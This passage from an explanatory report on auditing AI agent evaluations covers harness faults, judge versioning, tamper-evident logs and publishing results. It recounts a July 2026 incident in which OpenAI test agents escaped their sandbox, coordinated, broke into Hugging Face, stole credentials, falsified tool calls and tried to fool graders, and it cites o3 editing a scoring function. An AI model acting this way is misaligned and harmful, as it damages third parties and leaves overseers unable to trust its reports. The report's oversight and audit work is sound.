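The second model usually reruns the tests when their output is missing, so the fault causes trouble mainly in combination with the original model. *When Agents Fail* measures such combinations with an *interaction residual*, which can be adapted to this table. The original model's average rate is 45%, the average with an empty result is 47.5%, and the average of all four cells is 26.25%. If the effects of the model and the fault added up, the top left cell would be 45 + 47.5 − 26.25 = 66.25%. It is 85%, almost 19 points higher.

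If the second model had also made 17 false claims, the tester could reasonably have blamed the harness for nearly all of the problem. An empty result is ambiguous because many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed.

A comparison of models can mislead when the harness suits one of them better. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, with the same scaffold. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points in a rerun. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the system prompt didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. That subset leaves out the slow tasks, so it doesn't prove the newer model is better overall, but the time limit probably explains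 much of its apparent decline.

Finally, the tester runs the original model in a different harness. This has to be a fresh run because the recorded steps depend on the old harness's tools and prompts. If the false claims disappear, the result is consistent with the diagnosis but is weak evidence for it, because a new harness changes many things at once. It is more useful to make the second harness deliberately return an empty result. If the model claims success in 15 of 20 runs there too, the tendency is not specific to the first harness.

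Together, the experiments separate the main explanations:

| Pattern of false claims | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They stop after the repair, and the fault misleads most models | A harness bug; the tester should withdraw any finding about this model |
| They stop after the repair, and the fault rarely misleads other models | Both the harness and the model |
| They continue after the repair, but only with this model | The model |
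| They continue after the repair with every model tried | The task or its instructions, or a weakness that the models share |
| They continue after the repair, but stop in another harness | A second fault in the first harness, or a poor match with this model |

### When both are at fault

In the invented case, the bug produced an empty result, and the original model usually responded with a false claim. It made no such claim in 3 continuations, so the empty result did not force it to. Repairing the harness would be enough to get a fair pass rate, but the model would still tend to make false claims when a result is missing, and a customer whose software sometimes loses a result would encounter them.

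The tester should therefore report two findings. The first is the pass rate from new runs in the repaired harness. The second, in a separate entry, is that the model claimed success in 17 of 20 continuations when the test result was empty. That entry should include the empty result, because readers told only that "the model lies about test results" would not learn about the bug. The tester should also keep the affected runs, since they are the evidence of the behaviour.

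The model's reasoning, if the log contains it, can help distinguish carelessness from deception. A model that reports that the tests passed may have reasoned "No output, so I assume the tests passed", which is a bad inference, or "Nobody will see the output, so I can say the tests passed", which is much more serious.

In one of the transcripts that Hall and Thompson used, both the model and the test were at fault. OpenAI's o3 was building a system for a programming contest problem when it noticed that it shared a software library with the grader. It edited the scoring function to accept every submission, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would then treat them all as correct. The test's designers had left the grader within the agent's reach, but o3 understood what the function was for and changed it deliberately. All of the judges labelled this reward hacking, as the human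 reviewers had. The test still needed repair, because an honest agent could have changed the shared library by accident.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a named person decide whether the model or the test is at fault when the decision would change a published result, remove a task or assign responsibility within an organisation. The record should keep the software's proposed explanation separate from the one the person signed. This seems especially worthwhile in mixed cases, where experiments can show what would have happened without the bug but not how much to blame the model.

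### Version tags for the analysis

Changing the judge can alter the number of flagged runs, just as changing the grader can alter a score. The analysis therefore needs its own version tags for the judge's model, prompt and definitions.

Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, stores many of the necessary details, including the judge models, their settings and the definition of each label. It also links each label to the transcript turns it describes, so a reviewer can read the evidence. Others can rebuild the report from the stored results without calling the judges again and possibly getting different labels.

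The tool can also run a judge several times to see which labels are stable. In one long run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave 474 of them the same research-activity label every time. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a stable label isn't necessarily correct, since a model can repeat the same error. An optional second check has a similar weakness, because the checking model sees the earlier answer.

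In the case of the missing test output, Transect's built-in judge for dividing a run into phases couldn't detect that the output was empty. It reads the names of the agent's tools and excerpts of up to 300 characters from the agent's messages and reasoning, but not the tool results. An auditor would have to write a custom check. The default selection also favours successful attempts, so anyone investigating failures needs to change it and record the change.

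Transect's tables have a version number for their format, but this doesn't identify the software version or the full configuration. An auditor has to store those separately, along with the source transcripts, the list of selected runs and any custom code.

Auditors increasingly have coding agents write this custom code, which can introduce further errors. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that these agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that none of this is apparent in the final output. It proposes having the agent write the analysis as a plan whose steps a person can inspect. In the invented case, the plan should define a false claim before anyone arrives at the count of 17.

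## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of the records

The best way to find the cause of an agent's behaviour is to change one part of the set-up and run the model again, but this is not always possible. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then deactivated the main model involved, so outside investigators had to work out what the agents had done from the records alone.

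OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a particular software vulnerability, to measure the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their isolated test environment on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own.

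### What the investigators had

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of their message board. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack from its side.

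| Record | Where it came from | Size | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including the models' reasoning | OpenAI | About 1,300, most of them very long | Times of single actions; small parts of most runs |
| Message board | A server inside OpenAI | 1.2 million entries | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Hugging Face's list of actions | A machine outside both companies, compared with Hugging Face's own logs | About 17,600 actions | The agents' reasoning; anything Hugging Face couldn't recover |

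Agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as an entry, so 87% of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of about 6,000 files. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 other messages. Counting each entry as a message would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold, the kind of mistake Bosch found in the logs of a coding-agent system.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the list of actions came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered only some of those logs, and the agents could have altered them because they had administrator access to the machine. The list is credible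 mainly because Hugging Face could match actions in it to entries in its own platform logs.

### Missing times and missing steps

Each of OpenAI's transcripts had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for tool results that happened to contain the current time, such as the output of a `date` command, and spaced the actions between them evenly.

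Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 240. This method puts entry 220 at 14:05, but if a single command just after entry 204 took eight minutes, entry 220 happened at about 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered stretches where times were easier to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions. For the ten that fell between known times, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

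Errors of that size hardly matter in an hourly chart of activity, but they make it difficult to tell which agent learned from which. At least three agents seem to have used one technique before another agent announced it to the rest, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed times may be wrong.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the run because an agent's container sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript and from the agent's memory. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended before the run was over.

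Some of the surviving content was false. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the systems that held the data and had to request it from OpenAI.

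### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators used the message board to estimate how much of the transcript record was missing. If they had all the relevant transcripts in full, every message on the board should match an action in one of them. They drew 100 messages at random from the period between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

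| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These published figures add up to 101. In the text, Wijk and colleagues report six messages with a known agent but no known action, while the table lists seven, so one message probably appears in two rows.

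They conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only slightly over 90% of it. A sample of 100 messages can't quite establish the first figure. If the search traced 99 messages to an agent, the 95% interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. For the 93 messages with a known action, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

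In early August the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An earlier round of tracing suggested that these contained a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators learned about the falsified tool calls only after they had this larger set. Without the message board for comparison, they could easily have taken the 285 very long transcripts for a nearly complete record.

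The estimate covers only activity on the board, so the sample could not include agents that joined the attack without posting, or messages that had been deleted. Agents tried to delete and edit messages, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator rights on the servers that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.

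### The cost of reading the records

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They took no payment. That is roughly $300 in credits per transcript, although the credits also covered the analysis of the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but often had to accept the agents' reports. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this behavior was malicious and deceptive. The search for falsified tool calls missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the true share is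 probably above 7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have. They also think the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

Safety filters were another obstacle. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked its analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. Anyone who may have to audit a cybersecurity test should arrange in advance for a model that can read the transcripts.

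### What an outside log would have changed

Suppose OpenAI's harness had sent each event, as it happened, to an append-only log on a separate system that the agents couldn't reach, and had given an outside party the head of the log every hour.

| Problem | Would this log have solved it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No times for single actions | Yes | The recorder stamps each event when it arrives |
| Activity lost at resets | Yes | A reset adds an entry and leaves the earlier ones in place |
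| Transcripts that stop early | Mostly | Events that reached the recorder survive, and a missing closing entry reveals that the record may be incomplete |
| Possible edits after a run | Yes, for anchored entries | An edited entry no longer matches the anchor |
| Possible redaction before handover | Mostly | OpenAI could withhold an entry, but the investigators would see that it was missing |
| Falsified tool calls | No | The recorder stores whatever result it receives |

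The incident is direct evidence for keeping the record out of an agent's reach. Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. The existing set-up therefore gave partial protection, but it still lost activity at resets.

Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in a real transcript, but they can't rule it out because agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. Hourly anchors outside the company would have shown whether any entries from the attack on Hugging Face were changed later.

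With anchors, readers would also have to rely much less on OpenAI's statement about redaction. The investigators received their last transcripts in mid-August. Hashes from 8 to 13 July would have fixed the transcripts' contents a week before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the record, but outsiders cannot confirm that it didn't. To keep some details confidential, OpenAI could have replaced those entries with their hashes, which would have shown exactly where it had withheld something.

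Exposing the falsified tool calls would take a second recorder, like the one in *Hearsay*, placed where the agent can't interfere with it. The investigators had no such record, but the agents' reasoning helped because it often described what they were testing and whether it had worked. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter that part of the transcript. The investigators would have found the tests much harder to recognise in a log without reasoning, such as Agent Flight Recorder's.

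OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues identify one. It would help resolve the discrepancy if each transcript had a version tag that recorded which program made it and at what point that program captured the tool results.

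### Records in several hands

Hugging Face's records showed what the attackers did but not who they were. When the company published its disclosure, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and reported them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI's transcripts could have identified the agents all along, but the two companies needed Hugging Face's records to learn that they were investigating the same event.

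Separate records can also confirm each other. Hugging Face's list and OpenAI's message board both show activity peaking on 11 July. The last action on Hugging Face's list is from 13 July, and the transcripts indicate that the agents lost access that day.

The different records led to different conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. An analysis agent classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate.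 Without the reasoning, a list of commands might look the same for either motive.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a further record, which came to light in September. Outside researchers reassembled over 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from links on a public web service. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found itself, but it hadn't known about these links. Agents had tried to remove traces of their work, but the links were still public more than two months after the attack.

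For earlier events, the investigators had to rely on OpenAI alone. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no messages from the ten days before that date. OpenAI assured them they weren't missing any critical steps. It also reports that it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July, so someone may still be able to check.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI has announced changes to how it monitors research systems. It is setting a common standard for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative actions, and adding sensors to the machines that host agents. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building tools to stop a test quickly across the company.

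OpenAI's largest change is to extend automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its frontier models. It eventually aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

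The changes OpenAI announced don't include measures to protect log integrity, such as append-only storage, hashes, outside anchors, timestamps for individual actions, or the preservation of activity through resets. OpenAI may have such measures without publishing them. The new monitoring should shorten any future incident, but it depends on accurate transcripts, because a falsified tool result can mislead a monitor as it can a human reader.

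The sensors on host machines could help fill this gap by providing a second record of what each machine ran. OpenAI would have to store their output where agents can't reach it, which may be difficult. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's existing security monitoring tool.

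## Publishing agent results so that others can check them

Someone who sees a benchmark score in a paper or on a leaderboard usually has only the published report, whereas the investigators of the OpenAI incident could visit the company's offices and ask for more transcripts. In *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, a review of 18 papers, Li (2026) warns that missing details about the test often make the results impossible to reproduce. A published report could fit most of those details on one page.

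### One result, fully reported

In an invented example, a tester runs an agent on a benchmark of 50 software repair tasks, with four attempts at each. A report that others could check would contain these items:

| Item | Entry for the invented result |
|---|---|
| Result | The agent passed 121 of 188 counted runs, or 64.4% |
| Run manifest | The file and its hash; the same manifest for every run |
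| Register of runs | 200 run identifiers, anchored at 09:00 on 5 October, before the first run |
| Runs planned, started, finished and counted | 200, 198, 192 and 188 |
| Reasons for the gaps | 2 never started because a machine was unavailable; 6 crashed; 4 were attempts at a task that needs a package no longer available online |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 5.7 points for new tasks of the same kind, 2.2 points for a repeat on the same tasks |
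| Grader | Commit of the build-and-test script; empty submissions count as failures |
| Judge | Model, prompt and definition used to look for cheating; it flagged 9 runs, and two people read those and 40 others and found none |
| Logs | Address of the archive and the final hash of the log; transcripts for 40 tasks are public, the other 10 are available on request |
| Missing or withheld material | The provider returned only summaries of the model's reasoning |
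| Corrections | None as of 9 October |

The run counts let a reader work out how much the 12 uncounted runs could change the score. It would be 121 out of 200 (60.5%) if all 12 had failed and 133 out of 200 (66.5%) if all had passed.

The rule for empty submissions can matter just as much. In a set of NVIDIA slides, *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus asks whether testers score truncated or empty responses as zero or drop them. If an agent passes 120 of 200 runs and submits nothing in 10 of the others, its score is 60% when testers count the empty runs as zero and 63.2% when they drop them.

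The report gives two standard errors because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Treating all 188 runs as independent gives √(0.644 × 0.356 / 188), or 3.5 points. But four attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, so they provide less information about the agent's general ability than attempts at four different tasks. If the pass rates of the 49 remaining tasks have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40 / √49, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval for the pass rate on similar new tasks is then about 53% to 76%.

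Someone who repeats the test on the same 49 tasks should expect less variation, because their difficulty stays the same. The standard error for a repeat here is about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A repeat score of 61% would therefore be unremarkable, but 50% would be a good reason to compare the manifests.

The judge's entry is informative only because people also read runs the judge hadn't flagged. Finding no cheating in 40 of those runs is still consistent with cheating in up to about 7% of all unflagged runs, at 95% confidence.

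### Runs that nobody publishes

Even a perfect log of every published run gives no evidence about the runs a tester left out. If a tester runs the whole test five times and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 2.6 points too high on average, assuming a standard error of 2.2 points between repeats. Chlebus lists reporting the best run instead of the average as a bad practice, along with choosing whichever prompt gives the best score.

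Testers can also select results one run at a time, perhaps without intending to. A tester who sees a failure may suspect the machine and run the task again, but has no such reason to question a pass. Suppose an agent passes 64% of its runs, and the tester blames the machine for a quarter of the failures without good reason. The tester then repeats 9% of all runs, and 64% of those repeats pass. This raises the score by almost 6 points, to 69.8%, even though every published transcript is genuine and every hash is valid.

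Medicine has a similar problem with clinical trials that researchers leave unpublished when the results disappoint. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. A test of an agent is much easier to register, because the harness can do it automatically:

1. Before the test, the harness gives every planned run an identifier and lists it with its task and the hash of its manifest. The list also contains the rules for retries, exclusions and stopping early.
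2. The harness sends a hash of the list to an outside party.
3. When a run starts, the harness adds its identifier to an append-only log.
4. When the run ends, the harness adds the outcome and the final hash of the transcript. If the run crashes, the program that launched it writes this entry.
5. A retry gets a new identifier with a link to the old one, and both stay in the log.

Suppose one of the four attempts at task 11 had disappeared. An auditor would see this:

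| Run | Registered | Start entry | Closing entry | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | Yes | Yes | Passed | Published |
| 042 | Yes | Yes | Failed | Published |
| 043 | Yes | Yes | None | Missing |
| 044 | Yes | No | Machine unavailable | None exists |

Run 043 started, but the log has no outcome for it. The launching program may have crashed too, or the tester may have switched off the recorder after seeing a failure. The auditor can't tell from the register which happened, but can ask about run 043 specifically, and the model provider's records could show how far it got. Without a register, the tester could publish runs 041 and 042 as "run 1" and "run 2", and nobody would have a reason to ask about a missing run.

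A tester can still practise before registering a test. This is often legitimate, because people need to debug a harness, and it does less harm than choosing the best of several finished tests. If the tester tries five prompts and registers a new test of the best one, any luck that helped that prompt win doesn't affect the new runs. A dishonest tester could register a test and then submit saved runs, but the dates on the provider's request records would expose this, unless the tester and the provider are the same company.

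The tester could also register ten tests and publish the results of only one. For results that matter to the public, the tester should therefore keep the register in a public log, under their usual name or signing key, so that readers can see all ten tests.

### Correcting a result without erasing it

In November, the tester in the invented example learns that the grader rejected some correct dates because they included a time zone. The tester repairs the grader, regrades all 188 stored submissions and adds a second entry to the published record:

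| Entry | Date | Grader | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 October | First commit | 121 of 188 (64.4%) | Original result |
| 2 | 12 November | Second commit | 124 of 188 (66.0%) | Time-zone fault; 4 failures became passes and 1 pass became a failure |

Entry 2 also contains the hash of entry 1 and a list of the five affected runs. Anyone who quoted 64.4% in October can see where the number came from and why it changed. If the tester had replaced the number on the page, the earlier quotation would look like a mistake. The tester also has to regrade every other model on the leaderboard, or the correction will favour one of them, as happened with CORE-Bench.

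A withdrawn result should stay visible too. When Kapoor and colleagues excluded the TauBench scaffold that contained leaked test items, they kept it in their table of scaffolds, with a note that the leak had invalidated its results. Anyone else using the same scaffold from the benchmark's official repository can learn of the leak from that note, which a silent deletion would have prevented.

### What benchmark projects and developers release

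Some projects already publish much of this material. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their HAL leaderboard runs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing logs with their scores.

Chlebus reports that, starting with its Nemotron 3 Nano model, NVIDIA has released the full test configuration with each model, including the exact prompts, sampling settings and scoring, and step-by-step instructions for repeating the test. A published result should include the configuration and instructions so that other people can run the test again, and logs so that they can check what happened the first time.

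A recipe is less reliable for a hosted model, because some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. They also warn that services such as OpenRouter may by default use one name for versions of a model that differ in *quantization*, which is how coarsely the model's numbers are rounded to save memory. The original logs may be the only lasting evidence of how a hosted model behaved on the day of the test.

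Publishing more results doesn't necessarily make them comparable. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier work on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold. A shared format for results would at least make differences in scaffolds easy to find. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, offers a common file format for scores, models and settings, and a separate one for results on individual test items. A program could search these files for every score obtained with a particular scaffold, if testers fill in that field.

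Kirgis and colleagues also recommend standard formats for logs, although they think the variety of formats is useful for now because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor design. They think log analysis isn't yet standard practice because it takes time and money, and because evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. Better tools would reduce the time and expense. To address the lack of consequences, they propose that developers release logs by default whenever they announce a model's benchmark results, with restricted access where necessary, and that leaderboards do the same.

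They also propose a public registry of the known faults in each benchmark. The best argument for it may be their own experience with TauBench Airline, where they spent time finding faults that a team at Amazon had already found. A registry would also help readers of old scores, who have no easy way to learn about such faults. They suggest asking companies that use agents which failures matter most in their line of work.

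Several of the people who wrote these recommendations work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so they have an interest in the tools' wider use. But the recommendations don't depend on any one product, and the faults that log analysis has uncovered are good evidence that it is worthwhile.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, though they agree in principle that the money would be better spent on building benchmarks without faults. The faults in SWE-bench and CORE-Bench support this argument, since experienced teams built both benchmarks and the faults became apparent only after agents had attempted the tasks many times.

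### Leaked answers

Publishing logs can damage a benchmark because the transcript of a successful run usually contains the task and a working solution. Future models may learn the answer in training or find it online during a test. Kapoor and colleagues have already caught agents searching for a benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving its tasks.

HAL encrypts the logs it uploads and provides a way to decrypt them. This keeps the text out of datasets scraped from the web, but an agent that can download a file and follow instructions could still decrypt it. A benchmark's developers can get stronger protection by publishing the logs for only some tasks, as in the invented report.

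If the tasks are private, the tester can publish a hash of each transcript on the day of the result and release the transcripts when the benchmark is retired. Each hash is computed with a random string so that nobody can work out a short transcript by hashing guesses. The tester releases these strings with the transcripts, and anyone can then check that the transcripts match the hashes. The tester should announce the release date in advance, because the hashes don't help readers if the transcripts are never released.

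Readers can get some assurance before then. Once the hashes are public, an outside evaluator can pick runs at random and ask to see those transcripts in confidence. Suppose 20 of 200 runs contain a serious fault. A random sample of 10 would miss all of them about 34% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 3% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the runs after the hashes are published, because otherwise the tester could replace the requested transcripts.

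### Privacy, trade secrets and hidden reasoning

Transcripts may also contain personal data or confidential business information. Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with *gated access*, in which a developer shows the full transcripts to independent evaluators but not to the public. Recorders that use a separate key for each event can limit which events each evaluator can read.

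Redaction can also remove the evidence for a conclusion, so a report should state who could redact it, what they removed and whether any conclusion depends on the missing parts. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors progress faster.

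METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, but have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that other experts might have interpreted differently.

The amount a company redacts from a review is meaningful only alongside a description of what the evaluators saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact the review and redacted nothing. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less confidential evidence to remove.

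Companies are beginning to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside experts should examine it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself. It adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

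Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing AI companies have got ahead of the science. People have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra argues that experts can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

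Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of claim. Evaluators have a settled method for checking whether 121 of 188 runs passed, so two competent evaluators with the same logs should get the same answer, and the public can reasonably accept one evaluator's confirmation. People are much more likely to disagree about whether a transcript shows that a model would be dangerous in other circumstances, so more of them need to see the evidence. A developer that can release only a few transcripts should therefore choose those behind its most contested conclusions.

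Several providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text, so testers can't publish the full reasoning. The tester's report should say whether the log contains full reasoning, summaries or no reasoning, since readers may otherwise mistake a summary for the model's own words. A provider could return a hash of the hidden text with each reply. If a dispute arose, an evaluator could read the text at the provider's offices and use the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed.

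### The cost of keeping and reading logs

Storage space is a weak reason not to publish text logs. At about four characters per token, HAL's 2.5 billion tokens take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Screenshots and copies of whole containers take up far more, but the tester can save space by storing each unchanged file once and referring to it by its hash.

Reading the logs is more expensive, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that it still costs less than running more tests. They point out that an agent typically resends its growing conversation at every step, while a judge reads the full transcript only a few times. In a run of 100 steps, the agent's model may process about 50 times the final length of the conversation. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the gap.

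The available figures are less favourable to Kirgis and colleagues' argument. HAL's runs cost an average of $1.84 each, while the UK AI Security Institute paid about £3.30 per transcript to scan failed cybersecurity runs with GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough, because those transcripts were probably much longer than HAL's and the scan read them one message at a time, but it shows that reading a run can cost about as much as producing one. Kirgis and colleagues also claim that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, which seems right when nobody has yet checked the benchmark for faults.

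Publishing the logs also lets others share the cost of reading them. Outsiders can look for problems the tester didn't think of and can use cheaper or better judges later. A small academic team that can't afford a full review can still publish its logs and say how many it has read.

### What official texts require

No major official text seems to require testers to publish transcripts of benchmark runs. The closest US text is AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published it as a draft in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

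The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about transcripts. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a test of an agent, these samples could be transcripts.

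Five transcripts are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check its result. If a harness bug affects 5% of runs, five random transcripts will miss it about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The AI Office can't tell from the samples alone whether the developer picked them at random. If the developer had registered its runs, the office could choose which ones to inspect by their identifiers. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but leaves open what that means in practice.

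The AI Act's logging rules, in Articles 12 and 19, apply to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, and are not rules about test transcripts. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Neither article requires the logs to be tamper-evident or public.

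The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Neither timetable affects ordinary benchmark runs, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

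Annex IV of the Act comes closer to what an auditor of test results needs. It requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it.
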